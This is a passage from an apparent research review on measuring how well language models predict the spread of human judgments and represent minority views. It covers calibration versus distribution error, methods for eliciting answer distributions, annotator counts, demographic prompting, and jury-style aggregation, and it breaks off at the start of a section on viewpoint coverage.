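In most of machine learning, "calibration" has a different meaning from D5. It means that a model's confidence matches how often it is correct. For example, of all the answers a calibrated model gives with 90 percent confidence, nine in ten should be right.

The usual measure is expected calibration error. Evaluators group items by the probability the model gives to its top answer, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. They need gold labels to decide which answers are correct.

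*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) showed that calibration error, when measured against the majority label, penalises a model that predicts the distribution of human answers perfectly. Suppose that annotators split 60 to 40 on every item. A model that gives the majority answer a probability of 0.6 matches the human split exactly. Its top answer is always the majority label, so its accuracy is 1, but its confidence is 0.6, which gives a calibration error of 0.4. A model that gives the majority answer a probability of 1 has a calibration error of 0, even though its total variation distance from the human distribution is 0.4 on every item.

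Calibration error also penalizes correct predictions of human disagreement on real data. Baan and colleagues used ChaosNLI, a collection of natural language inference items with 100 human labels each, chosen because earlier annotators had been divided. They computed the calibration error of an "oracle" that outputs the exact share of annotators who chose each label. Its error was 0.25, worse than RoBERTa's 0.14, even though RoBERTa's top answer matched the majority only 74 percent of the time.

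Replacing the gold label with a randomly chosen annotator's answer would fix the 60–40 example, but errors on different items could still cancel out. For example, a model might predict that 60 percent of annotators will call each comment offensive, when the true share is 90 percent for half of the comments and 30 percent for the rest. The true shares average 60 percent, so the calibration error is 0, although every prediction is off by 30 percentage points.

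Baan and colleagues therefore compare the model with people on each item, in three ways:

- **Entropy error** is the model's entropy minus the human entropy. It shows whether the model is too certain or too uncertain, but not whether it favours the right answer.
- **Ranking score** is the share of items on which the model puts all the options in the same order as people do. It ignores how large the shares are.
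- **Distribution error** is the total variation distance, and it is zero only if every share is right.

Temperature scaling, a common method for correcting overconfident models, looks less effective by these measures than by ordinary calibration error. It raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1, so a temperature *T* above 1 flattens the distribution. For RoBERTa, it cut the ordinary calibration error from 0.14 to 0.03, but the average distribution error fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. Fewer items had very large errors, but fewer were almost perfect too, because the method flattens predictions whether or not people disagree about the item.

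Ordinary calibration is still the right test when a model must estimate how likely it is to miss the majority answer, but it doesn't measure D5. A model can improve on one while getting worse on the other.

### How close a perfect model would come

The human shares are estimates, as Wu and Bodhwani point out, so even a perfect model will not score zero. If the population splits 60 to 40 and five annotators label each comment, a model that predicts exactly that split will have an average total variation distance of about 0.17 from the soft labels. With ten annotators, the figure is 0.12, and with a hundred it is 0.04.

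Baan and colleagues used the human labels to estimate a realistic target for prediction error. For each item, they drew 20 of the 100 labels and treated the label shares in this sample as a prediction of the shares in the full set. Two such samples had almost the same spread of errors, while RoBERTa's errors ranged much higher, with or without temperature scaling. A shortage of annotators was therefore not the main cause of the model's remaining error.

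The number of annotators needed also depends on the metric. In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) trained models on ChaosNLI with different numbers of labels per item. KL divergence stopped improving at about 10 annotators, but entropy correlation needed 20 to 50. Most datasets of subjective judgments have about five annotators per item, so they are better suited to teaching a model roughly what share of people choose each label than which items are the most contested.

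### Three ways to get a distribution from a model

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared three ways of obtaining a distribution:

- **Option probabilities.** A language model computes a probability for every possible next word. Evaluators read off the probabilities of "A", "B" and so on at the point where the answer should come.
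- **Samples.** The model produces many answers, and evaluators count them. Meister and colleagues asked for 30 letters in one reply, such as "ABBBAAB", but others put the same question many times in separate conversations.
- **Stated percentages.** The model writes out its estimate, such as "A: 25%, B: 75%".

Different ways of getting a distribution from a language model can give different results. Meister and colleagues told models that a coin lands heads with a given probability and asked them to simulate a flip. The probabilities the models assigned to heads and tails were far from the given probability. The results were much closer when the models wrote out a sequence of 30 flips or stated the percentages.

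They then asked models to predict how groups of people had answered survey questions. These covered political and social opinions in the United States, attitudes in different countries, and how likely people were to read certain books. The table gives the average total variation distance from the real answers for the three models they tested in all three ways.

| Model | Stated percentages | 30-letter sequence | Option probabilities |
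|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.46 |

Giving every option the same share, which requires no knowledge of the group, would have scored 0.36. All three models did worse than that when judged by their option probabilities. GPT-4 appeared to be the worst of the three on this measure, but it was the best when judged by its stated percentages. Part of the sequences' error is unavoidable, because even 30 random draws from the true distribution would be off by 0.12 on average.

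On the American surveys and the books, Meister and colleagues also had crowd workers estimate the shares. GPT-4's stated percentages were off by 0.20, and the crowd workers' estimates by 0.25. Meister and colleagues acknowledge that this is an easy standard to beat, because people are known to be bad at guessing the opinions of political opponents. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are out of date, but the gaps between methods are a reason for caution about any later study that uses only one.

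The three methods measure different things. Stated percentages show what a model can report about public opinion, which is what a user needs when asking how people would judge a comment. Separate samples show what a thousand users would receive if each asked for a verdict. A model may state that readers split 60 to 40 and still give all thousand users the majority's verdict. It would then pass a test of D5 based on its estimates but fail a test of distributional pluralism based on its behaviour. Someone who wants to simulate a survey can avoid this problem by asking the model for percentages and using a random number generator to draw answers in those proportions.

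Adding examples to the prompt has mixed effects. Meister and colleagues showed models the distribution of people's actual answers to five similar questions, which improved predictions for every model except GPT-3.5. In the study by Ni and colleagues, five labelled examples improved predictions for hate speech but worsened predictions of which chatbot answers people prefer. In *Bridging the Gap*, Muscato, Li and colleagues (2025) asked four small open models to judge hateful, offensive and abusive posts, and found that prompts with examples often failed to capture the full range of human views. The answer distributions that Meister and colleagues used contain direct information about the group, which may explain why they helped more consistently.

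### Whether reasoning helps

Ni and colleagues found that reasoning models are worse at predicting disagreement, but their detailed results qualify this finding. They tested models with 8 to 671 billion parameters on posts from a hate speech dataset, Reddit comments labelled for positive, negative and ambiguous emotion, and ratings of chatbot answers. Chat models either answered directly or first reasoned step by step. The reasoning models were DeepSeek-R1 and its smaller relatives, which were trained on problems with checkable answers.

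For each task, they drew a random sample of 1,000 items and a sample of 200 contested items, on each of which a third to a half of the annotators chose the minority label. The next table gives the average total variation distance on the contested items when models stated percentages without seeing examples. The last column is ModernBERT, a much smaller model that Ni and colleagues trained on thousands of human label shares.

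| Contested items | Chat, direct | Chat, step by step | Reasoning models | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answers | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Hate speech | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Positive emotion | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Negative emotion | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.14 |

Step-by-step reasoning helped the chat models on all five tasks. The reasoning models did worse than chat models that reasoned step by step, but on four of the five tasks they did better than chat models that answered directly. Long reasoning is therefore not harmful in itself. Over all 50 comparisons, which include prompts with examples, the reasoning models came closer to people's judgments than their chat counterparts only 18 percent of the time on contested items. On the random samples, where annotators mostly agree, they came closer 62 percent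 of the time. Making the reasoning models think for longer rarely changed the results.

To find out why, Ni and colleagues read 40 cases where DeepSeek-R1 and the corresponding chat model made different predictions. In 85 percent, the reasoning model focused on the annotation guidelines and treated them as if everyone would apply them the same way, while the chat model took people's different backgrounds into account.

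None of the prompted models did well on the contested items. Because the minority share always lay between a third and a half, a program that answered "50–50" every time would never be off by more than 0.17, which is less than the average error of any chat or reasoning model in the table. That program would fail on the random samples, so a model that hedges about everything can score well on a test of only contested items. Larger models did better overall, but size improved their guesses of the majority label more reliably than their predictions on contested items.

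The study also compared stated percentages with ten repeated samples. On the contested items, the stated percentages were closer to the human shares in 98 percent of comparisons. This test somewhat favored the stated percentages, because the prompt for the repeated samples asked for the *most likely* human label. A model that follows this instruction perfectly should give the majority label all ten times, however divided people are. Accordingly, sampling was better for predicting the majority.

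The results are good evidence that skill at problems with one correct answer does not automatically carry over to predicting disagreement. They do not show how the strongest current models would perform, because the reasoning models tested are from early 2025 and their developers have changed training methods since.

### Learning from annotators' labels

In the 2025 Learning With Disagreements competition, 15 teams predicted human labels in four datasets. One task was to predict each item's soft label, and the other was to predict each annotator's label. The table shows the soft-label results, where lower scores are better. The "typical shares" baseline gives every item the most frequent distribution in the training data.

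| Dataset | Measure | Best system | Typical shares | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irony in online replies | Manhattan | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Sarcasm, six-point scale | Wasserstein | 0.75 | 1.17 | 1.54 |
| Paraphrases, eleven-point scale | Wasserstein | 0.98 | 3.23 | 3.35 |
| Language inference | Manhattan, adapted for several labels | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.68 |

The best systems beat the baseline by a wide margin on the last two datasets. This was easier because the same four people had labelled every item and had written explanations for their labels, which the leading systems used. An explanation can reveal its label, so these scores would not carry over to new comments without explanations.

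The irony data is closer to ordinary practice, with 506 annotators, about five per exchange, and no explanations. The best system's Manhattan distance corresponds to a total variation distance of 0.21, compared with 0.26 for predicting typical shares. Predicting individual annotators' labels was harder still. The winning system got 28.9 percent of the labels wrong, compared with 31.6 percent for always giving the most common label, and no other team did significantly better than that baseline. Some of the error probably can't be eliminated, because people often change their answers when they label the same text twice.

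The three top-ranked teams all predicted each annotator's label first, then added up the predictions to get the soft label. Doing well at D4 for individuals can therefore lead to doing well at D5 for the group. The winning team, Opt-ICL, put as many of an annotator's earlier labels in the prompt as would fit. These examples greatly improved its predictions, but the annotator's demographic details made almost no difference. Ignatev, Li and colleagues came second with a similar method that used ten examples per annotator (*DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*). However, every annotator in the test data had also appeared in the training data, so the competition did not test predictions for new annotators, which Orlikowski and colleagues found much harder.

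One team came joint first on irony by training directly on the competition's distance measure, adding extra data and averaging over several models. But training directly on the evaluation measure doesn't always work best. Kurniawan and colleagues tested 14 training methods, including some that optimised their new measures directly, and found that training on soft labels or on the annotators' separate labels worked better across the measures.

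In *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism detection in several Arabic dialects, training on soft labels brought predictions closer to the annotators' judgments on contested comments but moved them further away on unanimous ones. The models marked more comments as contested than the annotators did, and they were only slightly better than a simple method based on word frequencies at ranking contested comments above unanimous ones. A developer who looks only at the average distance across all comments could miss that predictions improved on one kind and worsened on the other.

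### Results from 2026

*LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two open models with about 8 billion parameters. Each model labelled the emotion in 2,000 Reddit comments 40 times, choosing from 28 categories. The average JS divergence from the human labels was 0.45 to 0.59, compared with 0.30 for a RoBERTa model trained on this dataset. The correlation between the entropy of the models' labels and the entropy of the human labels was 0.20 to 0.24, compared with 0.47 for RoBERTa.

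Disagreement explains only part of this gap. Even when all the annotators chose the same emotion, the four models' divergence was 0.31 to 0.56, compared with 0.10 for RoBERTa. Three of them predicted disapproval and annoyance too often and "neutral" too rarely. They tracked people's labels well for emotions with obvious words, such as gratitude, but poorly for those a reader must infer, such as realization. RoBERTa had learned how this dataset's annotators use the categories, and its lead may be inflated if its training data included some of the 2,000 comments.

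The study also relied on repeated samples, which may understate how well the models can represent disagreement. Inoshita and colleagues stress that random variation in a model's output differs from disagreement among people. Raising the sampling temperature from 0 to 1 made the answers more varied and brought all four models closer to people, but the improvement was only 0.02 for GPT-5.4-mini. Correcting the models' systematic errors afterwards reduced the divergence by 12 to 14 percent for three of them and made the fourth worse. Similarly, *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) cites a study by Kulmizev and colleagues in which language models' labels only partly reproduced human disagreement, with some models doing better than others.

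A more successful approach builds the distribution from imagined people. In *Demographic Pluralism*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used public statistics to list plausible groups in a country, such as older religious women, and had a model write several perspectives for each group. A model then predicted how someone with each perspective would answer a survey question, and the researchers averaged the predictions. They tested four open models with up to 14 billion parameters on 2,088 questions from surveys in 131 countries. Asking a model about the country directly gave an average JS distance of 0.32 to 0.42. The new method reduced this to between 0.27 and 0.29 without training on any survey answers.

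Wu and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning made three of the four models worse on the full set of questions and left the other about the same, which seems to contradict Ni and colleagues. The difference may arise because Wu and colleagues took the distribution from the model's option probabilities instead of stated percentages. After reasoning to a conclusion, a model may put most of its probability on the option that fits.

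This choice also makes it harder to tell why the new method works. Wu and colleagues read the option probabilities at a temperature of 0.1, which concentrates them heavily on the top answer, and averaging over many imagined people spreads them out again. Some of the gain could therefore come from the averaging rather than from accurate predictions about each group. Weighting the groups by their estimated share of the population should help if those predictions are accurate, but it gave slightly worse results than weighting them equally. Wu and colleagues found that predictions were less accurate for the groups with larger weights, which helps to explain this result.

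## Representing minority views

A model can closely match the overall distribution of human judgments and still fail people in the minority. Representation (D6) concerns this failure, which is hard to test partly because "minority" has more than one meaning.

### Rare answers, small groups and lone dissenters

Suppose an online comment mocks the accent of an immigrant community. In a city of 1,000 people, 700 call the comment rude, 200 call it hateful and 100 call it harmless. "Harmless" is a rare answer, and the people who give it may have nothing else in common.

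The 100 residents who speak with that accent are a small social group. Eighty of them call the comment hateful, 19 call it rude and one finds it harmless. The group's majority answer isn't especially rare, since 120 other residents also call the comment hateful, but most of the city doesn't choose it. The one accent speaker who finds the comment harmless is a lone dissenter, who disagrees even with people of a similar background.

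A model can represent one of these minorities accurately and misrepresent another. If it correctly predicts that 20 percent of the city will answer "hateful" but predicts that accent speakers will answer like everyone else, it represents the rare answers but gets the group's views wrong. If it predicts that every accent speaker will answer "hateful", it gets the group's main view right but is wrong about the 20 members who answer differently.

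### What an overall score misses

Two models predict the city's answers:

| | Rude | Hateful | Harmless | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | |
| Model A | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Model B | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

Both models misplace a tenth of the answers, but only Model A leaves out a view that one resident in ten holds. KL divergence distinguishes the models, because it is infinite for Model A and about 0.03 bits for Model B, but a single misclick can also make it infinite.

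A simpler check is to set a floor, such as 1 percent, and add up the human shares of the answers to which a model gives less than that. Model A scores 0.1 and Model B scores 0. Wu and Bodhwani similarly ask for evidence of "support preservation" in addition to a good match of frequencies. The floor check can't replace a distance measure, because a model could pass it by giving every rare answer 1 percent and the majority's answer the rest.

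Errors about groups can cancel out completely in an overall score. In Wu and Bodhwani's example, a model reverses the opinions of two equal-sized groups, and the total variation distance is 0.6 for each group but zero for the population.

A model's prediction for a small group can be far off while its overall prediction stays close, even if no other error cancels the mistake. If the group makes up a share *w* of the population and the prediction for it is off by *e*, the overall prediction shifts by only *w* × *e*. Suppose that a minority makes up 10 percent of the population, and that 20 percent of the minority and 80 percent of the majority prefer option A. The true overall share is then 74 percent. A model that predicts 80 percent for both groups is off by 6 points overall and by 60 points for the minority.

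Evaluators can avoid this by scoring each group separately and reporting the worst score as well as the average. But Wu and Bodhwani warn that more narrowly defined groups contain fewer people, so estimates of their opinions are less certain. If only ten members of an evenly split group have labelled a comment, the margin of error is about 31 percentage points. The more groups an evaluator checks, the more likely at least one will score badly by chance alone.

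### How many annotators it takes to notice a minority view

No score can reveal a view that the test data doesn't contain. If 10 percent of people hold a view, the probability that none of *n* randomly chosen annotators holds it is 0.9 to the power *n*.

| Annotators per text | Nobody records the view | At least two people record it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 8% |
| 10 | 35% | 26% |
| 20 | 12% | 61% |
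| 50 | 0.5% | 97% |

The last column matters because a single unusual label may be a mistake. With five annotators per text, a view that 10 percent of people hold is missing from the soft label more than half the time. When it is missing, a model that leaves it out scores better than one that includes it. To have a 95 percent chance of recording the view at least once, a dataset needs 29 annotators per text, or 149 for a view that 2 percent of people hold.

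These figures assume that annotators are a random sample of the population, which they rarely are. *Responsible Language Model Design for Complex Populations* (Fleisig, 2026) cites Prabhakaran and colleagues' finding that Black annotators are underrepresented in typical annotation pools. Hiring more people from the same pool is an inefficient way to fix this. If accent speakers make up 2 percent of a pool, a set of 20 annotators will include none about two-thirds of the time. As alternatives, Khurana and colleagues mention having people from a variety of backgrounds label each text and recruiting annotators from the group that a text targets. They add that deciding who should annotate what will require help from fields such as moral philosophy and social science.

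A project with a fixed budget must also choose between labelling more texts and hiring more annotators per text. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) studied this trade-off by creating artificial labels that resembled five real datasets, on topics such as toxicity and chatbot safety. They compared two simulated models, one that drew its answers from the same distribution as the human annotators and one that added random noise. They asked how many labels a test needs to show reliably that the noisy model is worse.

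For every dataset, 1,000 labels or fewer were enough on at least one measure, almost always with more than ten annotators per text. The best split between texts and annotators depended on the measure. Korn and Welty (2026) explain in *Building better AI benchmarks* that testing whether a model matches the majority vote generally calls for labeling more texts, while capturing the range of opinion takes more annotators per text. They think the usual one to five annotators are often too few.

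The 1,000-label figure is encouraging for comparing models overall, but that many labels can still miss minority views. With 20 annotators for each of 50 texts, a view held by 10 percent of people would be missing from the labels for about six texts. The simulated noise also affected every text, whereas a real model may be excellent for most people and poor for one group.

Related studies suggest that even more annotators may be necessary. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), the best number of annotators per item for a chatbot-safety dataset rose from 40 to 100 when the simulation accounted for each annotator's behaviour across items. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2026) found that few datasets have many separate labels per item, and several of those still don't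 have enough.

Researchers can get more from a limited budget for human ratings by collecting more of them from people whose judgments a model predicts badly. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) used language models to rate the politeness and offensiveness of texts, then used a small number of human ratings to correct the models' estimates of each group's average rating. As the human ratings came in, a program identified the kinds of people whose ratings the model predicted least accurately and requested more ratings from them.

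With GPT-5.2, people aged 50 and over were the hardest group to predict. For offensiveness, they received an average of 25.8 ratings, compared with 21.6 under random selection, and the error for this group fell from 5.6 to 5.2 percentage points. However, the average error across all age groups rose from 3.9 to 6.0 points because other groups received fewer ratings. Politeness showed the same trade-off, but the error for this group fell more and the average error rose less. Somebody therefore has to decide how much accuracy to give up for the majority to get a better estimate for the minority.

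### Whose opinions models match

Research on how well models represent groups has relied heavily on opinion surveys, which already record how different people answer. In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues introduced OpinionQA, which uses questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel to compare a model's answers with those of people in the United States, overall or by demographic group. It also measures whether the model's default answers resemble the same group across topics. Durmus and colleagues made similar comparisons across countries with GlobalOpinionQA.

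Sorensen and colleagues summarise the early results. On OpinionQA, post-trained models were less similar to the public than the same models before post-training. On GlobalOpinionQA, post-trained models concentrated on a few answers, whereas people's answers were spread out. Other studies from that period found that many models leaned towards the views of people who were male, white, American, liberal and wealthy.

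Sorensen and colleagues' own tests, which also used GlobalOpinionQA, found that models matched people's answers poorly. The Jensen-Shannon distance between Japanese and American answers was 0.26. Every model they tested, before or after post-training, was at least 0.33 from the Japanese answers and 0.36 from the American ones. The models were further from either country than the two countries were from each other.

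Some of that distance may come from the method researchers used to extract the answers, since the choice of method greatly affected GPT-4's scores in tests by Meister and colleagues. The results are also too old to describe current models.

A good score for a country is also weak evidence that a model represents the minorities within it. Wu and Bodhwani point out that a model may reproduce a country's apparent dominant norm and overlook substantial disagreement among its people. Surveys are also limited for D6 because they offer a fixed list of answers, so an opinion that the designers didn't think of can't appear in either the human or the model distribution.

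### When the majority outvotes the people a comment targets

Fleisig's thesis includes a 2023 study with Rediet Abebe and Dan Klein on the people whom a potentially hateful comment is about. The researchers argue that this small group's judgments deserve special attention because its members would suffer most of the harm and usually have the most relevant experience.

A majority vote gives annotators from small groups little influence. If a group makes up 10 percent of the annotators, and five annotators chosen at random label each comment, the group's members will be a majority on fewer than 1 percent of comments. On the rest, they can be outvoted even if they all agree.

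The 2023 study combined a model that predicted which groups a comment targets with one that used information about individual annotators to predict how each would rate it. Together they estimated how members of the targeted group would judge the comment, so that a moderator could see where the group probably disagrees with the majority. Compared with a model that ignored differences between annotators, the combined system was 22 percent better at predicting both individual ratings and the targeted group's average, and 33 percent better at predicting how much annotators' ratings varied.

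Information about annotators' online experiences and opinions proved very useful and reduced the need to ask about sensitive characteristics such as sexual orientation. This matters because people from small minorities are often the easiest to identify from demographic records.

Averaging the targeted group's judgments can still hide disagreement within the group. In Chance and colleagues' study of reclaimed slurs, members of the same community disagreed widely about which posts a platform should report. More experienced annotators also aren't always stricter. Fleisig cites a 2016 study by Waseem in which less experienced annotators were more likely than experienced ones to label posts as hate speech.

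Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022, lets the system's user choose whose views count. A model first learns to predict how individual annotators would judge a text. The user then specifies a jury's make-up, for example six women and six men, or a majority from the community under discussion. The system returns the predicted votes and an overall verdict. This makes the choice visible, whereas in an ordinary dataset it is hidden in how annotators were recruited.

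Fleisig objects that users may not know which group a comment targets, and may choose jurors likely to confirm their own opinion. Detecting the target automatically, as in the 2023 study, avoids some of these problems but can misidentify the group.

Even after choosing a jury, someone has to decide how to combine its judgments. Sorensen and colleagues suggest a family of formulas in which a single number, α, controls how much weight the least satisfied jurors get. If *j* is each juror's score for a chatbot's answer, the jury's combined score is:

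(average of *j*^(1 − α))^(1 / (1 − α))

At α = 0 this is the ordinary average, and as α grows it approaches the lowest juror's score. At α = 1, where the formula breaks down, the geometric mean takes its place. Suppose nine of ten jurors give one answer 0.9 and the tenth gives it 0.1, while all ten give another answer 0.6:

| α | Nine jurors at 0.9, one at 0.1 | All ten at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
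| 1 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Infinite | 0.10 | 0.60 |

The preferred answer changes between α = 1 and α = 2, and no fact about the jurors shows which value is right. A low α lets the majority overrule the dissenter, while a very high α gives any single juror a veto, whether that juror is the target of the abuse or its author. The formula also assumes that 0.1 means the same for every person, which Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge may be false.

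### Scoring a model person by person

Overall and group scores both hide lone dissenters. *PERSEVAL* (Lo, Casola and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework that can reveal them because it treats each pairing of a text and a person as a separate test item. It includes five English datasets on irony, abuse, hate speech, offensiveness and chatbot safety. The people in the test data are different from those who supplied the main training data, as they would be for a deployed system.

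PersEval calculates F1 over all labels, for each annotator, for each text, and for each demographic group. The annotator-level score gives every annotator equal weight, however many texts they labelled. On the hate speech data, a RoBERTa model given no information about the annotators scored 0.69 over all labels but 0.64 when averaged over annotators. It scored only 0.52 when averaged over texts, though this figure is hard to interpret because each text has only three or four labels on average.

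PersEval's standard scores can still hide which people a model serves worst, because it averages both the person-level scores and the scores of the groups within each category, such as age. Good results for one generation can then offset bad results for another. For D6, an evaluator would want to see the lowest scores or the full range.

Lo and colleagues also tested whether information about people helps. Giving RoBERTa the annotators' demographics raised its overall score on chatbot safety from 0.34 to 0.40, made almost no difference for hate speech (0.688 to 0.691) and slightly lowered the score for irony. Its chatbot safety score was higher still, 0.43, when it received a few labels from each test user and no demographics.

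The results for prompted models were just as mixed. Lo and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 and Mixtral to answer as a person with one of the user's traits, such as being a member of Generation X. They repeated this for each trait and took a majority vote over the answers. The score was higher than with a plain prompt in five of eight comparisons and lower in three. The vote also has an odd consequence for D6, since the answer based on the trait that makes a person's view unusual can be outvoted by the answers based on their other traits.

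Giving Llama five of a user's own earlier labels improved its score on four of the five datasets. On the fifth, a set of tweets about Brexit with only six annotators, the score fell from 0.50 to 0.33. Examples from users also made the predictions vary more between people, but didn't consistently bring the distribution of predictions closer to the human one. More varied predictions therefore don't by themselves show that a model represents people better.

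### What demographics can predict

A developer who has no labels from a minority group can instead ask a model to answer as a member of that group, which is called demographic prompting. Several studies advise against relying on this method.

In 2023, Orlikowski and colleagues added group information to a model that already learned from individual annotators. This brought no significant improvement, according to *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (Henderson, Omoomi and colleagues, 2025). The title of the 2023 paper refers to the "ecological fallacy", the mistake of drawing conclusions about individuals from facts about their group. The larger 2025 study by Orlikowski and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about new annotators.

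Mehrotra and colleagues cite several papers, including one from 2025 by Sun and colleagues, that found demographic prompts often work no better than generic ones. Mehrotra and colleagues' own results with GPT-5.2 support this. When GPT-5.2 rated offensiveness as if it were a person over 50, its estimate of that group's average was off by 28 percentage points. Its estimates from the two prompts without a persona were also off by more than 24 points.

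Stereotypes can be wrong about even the direction of a difference between groups. In Mehrotra and colleagues' sample, men rated comments as more offensive than women did, averaging 1.77 out of 5 compared with 1.58, though someone might expect the opposite.

Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, reach a more favourable conclusion because they asked the model to estimate what percentage of a group would find a comment toxic, rather than to predict one person's label. They used 120 comments, each labelled by at least 50 members of the relevant group. Other people, from inside and outside the group, made the same estimates.

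A single estimate from a GPT model was more accurate than a single person's estimate for every gender group in the study. This held even when the person belonged to the group. People tended to underestimate how many group members would object, and their estimates varied widely. Amin and colleagues explain the results by splitting the expected squared error of an average of *k* estimates into parts:

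error = bias² + γ*V* + (1 − γ)*V* / *k*

Here *V* is the variance of single estimates and γ is the correlation between their errors. More estimates shrink only the last term. Human estimates have a large *V*, so the average of a few is unreliable. People also share some errors, so asking more of them eventually stops helping. A model's estimates vary little, which gives it an advantage when the budget allows only one or two people.

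The findings are compatible with those of Orlikowski and colleagues, because a model can learn a lot about a group and still be nearly useless for predicting its individual members' answers. Suppose 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of an equally large group find a comment offensive. The 20-point gap matters for estimating group averages, but group membership explains only 4 percent of the variance in individual answers. Guessing a person's answer from their group would be right 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent without that information.

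Amin and colleagues also found that a single model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five labels from group members. This is a modest standard because, when a group is evenly split, the average of five members' labels is typically off by 22 percentage points, and the average of three by 29. With more labels, asking the group directly works better.

For D6, the most important result is that the model's advantage weakens for small groups, where models are least dependable and views are hardest to collect. On chatbot-safety data, errors grew as the target group became more specific, for example when the description combined several characteristics, and were generally larger for racial groups that make up a smaller part of the population. Humans were significantly better than most models at identifying which comments non-binary people and men judge differently. Turning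 on a model's reasoning mode sometimes made its estimates for non-binary people worse, apparently because the model began to apply a definition of toxicity instead of estimating what people think.

An accurate group average can still misrepresent the group. If 60 percent of its members object to a comment and a model playing 100 members objects every time, the model matches the majority but leaves out the 40 members who would disagree. Researchers call this flattening. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad labels can flatten complex perspectives into stereotypes, and Mehrotra and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Wang and colleagues as evidence that demographic prompts can misrepresent minority viewpoints. Amin and colleagues measured only averages, so their results can't show whether models avoid this problem.

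More personal information may help, but the evidence so far is weak. Henderson and colleagues tried to predict users' verdicts on a Reddit forum where people judge whether someone behaved badly in a dispute. They gave a model other comments by the same user, including statements about the user's age, hobbies, opinions or family. In their comparison of sampling methods, the model was most accurate, at 71.4 percent, when given five comments on similar situations. Since about 70 percent of verdicts were "not at fault", always giving that answer would have done almost as well. Selecting comments by the type of personal information they contained was no more accurate than drawing on a larger, unfiltered pool.

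Even a perfect estimate of people's views might not remove the need to consult them. Amin and colleagues accept that some high-stakes decisions require the participation of those affected, because participation makes the decision legitimate as well as better informed.

### Which minority views deserve representation

Khurana and colleagues want a model to represent "all perspectives", but they don't mean this literally. They treat an open call to exclude a group from society as monophonic, although its author presumably disagrees. They also leave open how far a model should consider an opinion that only one person holds. Any test of D6 therefore needs a rule for which missing views count as failures.

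Sorensen and colleagues offer one such rule. They consider an answer reasonable if it has suggestive evidence or significant public support. To apply the rule, they suggest surveying people, grouping similar answers, and keeping those that pass a further poll or have a minimum level of support. Developers may add restrictions, for example for safety.

This rule can count popular false beliefs as reasonable. If 30 percent of a population believe that a vaccine causes autism, the belief has significant support, even though the evidence is against it. Including it alongside the scientific finding would create false balance, a risk that Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest stating how much support or certainty each answer has, though they note that language models have struggled to do this. A stricter rule would let popularity make an answer reasonable only where evidence can't settle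 the question. A chatbot could still report that many people hold the false belief.

The opposite problem arises when a rare judgment has good reasons behind it. Suppose one annotator in 50 recognises a harmless-looking phrase as a coded insult used by an extremist movement. This reading might meet the first half of the criterion because the evidence makes it reasonable, but a 5 percent support threshold would exclude it. The annotator may know something the other 49 do not and might persuade them by explaining it, so counting votes before anyone gives reasons would discard the most informative label.

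Small groups face a further difficulty because their share depends on which population an evaluator chooses. Eighty percent of the accent speakers in the example call the comment hateful. If they make up 1 percent of a country and hardly anyone else agrees, their view has less than 1 percent support nationally. Sorensen and colleagues even allow an answer to count as correct if the overwhelming majority of people "across various backgrounds" would agree with it. Mentioning backgrounds gives small groups some protection, but only if an evaluator checks their answers separately.

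Fleisig's argument about targeted groups suggests that a view can also deserve inclusion because the people who hold it are affected and well informed, however few they are. This criterion works better for the accent speakers than a national threshold does. But it requires someone to decide whom a comment targets, and people on both sides of a political dispute may claim to be the victims. It also doesn't help with questions such as whether a joke is funny, where nobody has a special stake.

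Hateful views are the hardest case, because a convinced racist may understand a comment perfectly, apply the same standard every time, and have many supporters. Such a person could meet the conditions for a valid dissenting label, so a developer who excludes their labels is making a moral judgment. The developer can defend that judgment by arguing that a filter which follows racists' labels would expose their targets to more abuse. But the developer should state the judgment explicitly, since a vague safety rule could also exclude unpopular opinions that threaten nobody.

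The right rule also depends on what the model is for. Lo and colleagues cite Fortuna and colleagues (2022), who observe that understanding how white supremacists view hate speech could be informative, but that systems trained on their labels would hurt marginalised communities. A researcher studying extremism may need a model that predicts those labels accurately, while a forum needs a filter that ignores them. A benchmark that gives both models the same score for D6 would be wrong about one of them.

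## Covering several viewpoints in written answers

Survey questions have a fixed list of options, so an evaluator can compare how often a model and people choose each one. But a chatbot asked whether the city should create more car-free streets answers in paragraphs. To test for Overton pluralism, where one answer sets out the range of reasonable views, an evaluator has to find out which views people hold and then decide which of them the answer contains.

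### Coverage and validity

Wu and Bodhwani propose two fractions for scoring such an answer. Coverage is the share of human-supported views that the answer contains, and validity is the share of the answer's views that people support:

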